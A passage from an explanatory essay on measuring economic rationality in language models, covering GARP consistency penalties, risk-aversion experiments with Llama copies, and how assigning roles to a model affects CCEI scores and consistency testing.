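Andrews stresses a larger limitation. A model that satisfies every axiom has well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function, but "both could be terrible". A model could reduce the GARP penalty to zero by dividing every budget equally, even when shopping for someone who eats only bread. The penalty can therefore only supplement training that teaches a model what to aim for.

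Buchanan and Foster's final experiment illustrates how little consistency says about aims. They trained two copies of a Llama model to value a portfolio at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β is the aversion to risk. One copy had a target β of 0.0001 and the other 0.0045. Offered a return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, or 18 percent with a standard deviation of 55, the first should take the riskier portfolio (about 17.7 against 5.0) and the second the safer one (4.4 against 2.9). On new questions, the copies came very close to their targets, with estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both always preferred portfolios that were better in both respects, and their rankings were transitive at least 95 percent of the time. A client with little money to lose would care very much which copy was in charge, but these tests would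 hardly help to tell them apart.

### One model in several roles

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave budget tasks to OpenAI's o1-mini in different roles. The model's average CCEI was 0.916 as a non-specialist, 0.298 as an economist, and 0.127 as a biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialization can conflict with economic rationality, although the roles differed only in their instructions, not in the model's training.

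These scores are suspiciously low. To score 0.125 on two budgets, Maria would have to spend all her money on bread when a loaf costs eight times as much as an apple, and all of it on apples when the prices are swapped. An average of 0.127 looks more like a problem with the prompts, or with how the software read the answers, than like a biotechnologist's actual preferences. Wen's table also gives GPT-3.5 a score of 0.873, far below what Chen and colleagues reported. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have no established guidelines for designing economic experiments on language models, and offer eight practical tactics.

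Other studies found smaller effects from assigning roles. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to play roles such as a young child, an elderly person and a college graduate, and neither its consistency nor its estimated preferences changed. In an experiment from *LLM economicus* (2024), GPT-4 became less averse to losses when it played a teenager, but its choices shifted differently when it advised one.

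A model may not need to make the same choices in every role. If it shops for Maria, who likes only bread, and then for Tom, who likes only apples, its combined purchases may violate GARP even though it served both of them perfectly. Andrews therefore recommends assigning one role for each set of questions and testing for consistency only within that set. But Andrews would also word the same question in several ways and count any resulting violations against the model.

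So Andrews counts two choices as different if the roles differ, but not if only the wording does. An economist studying Maria has to find out which differences matter to her, whereas a developer can decide which differences should matter to a model and train it accordingly. The rule is therefore a reasonable standard for a product, but we can't use it to learn which differences the model already responds to.

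Treating a model as several choosers weakens the test in the same way as dividing options. If each role is a separate chooser, only circular preferences within a single role count against utility maximization. If every prompt creates a new chooser, no pattern of choices counts against it.

When real money is involved, it may be better to group choices by whose money it is. Suppose a company runs two copies of a model, one instructed to be cautious and the other to be bold. The cautious copy sells a gamble for €4, and the bold one buys it back for €7. Each copy may satisfy every axiom, but the company has lost €3. To detect this, a tester would have to combine the choices of both copies. Combining them would be a mistake if the copies worked for two people with separate money, who could reasonably have different tastes.
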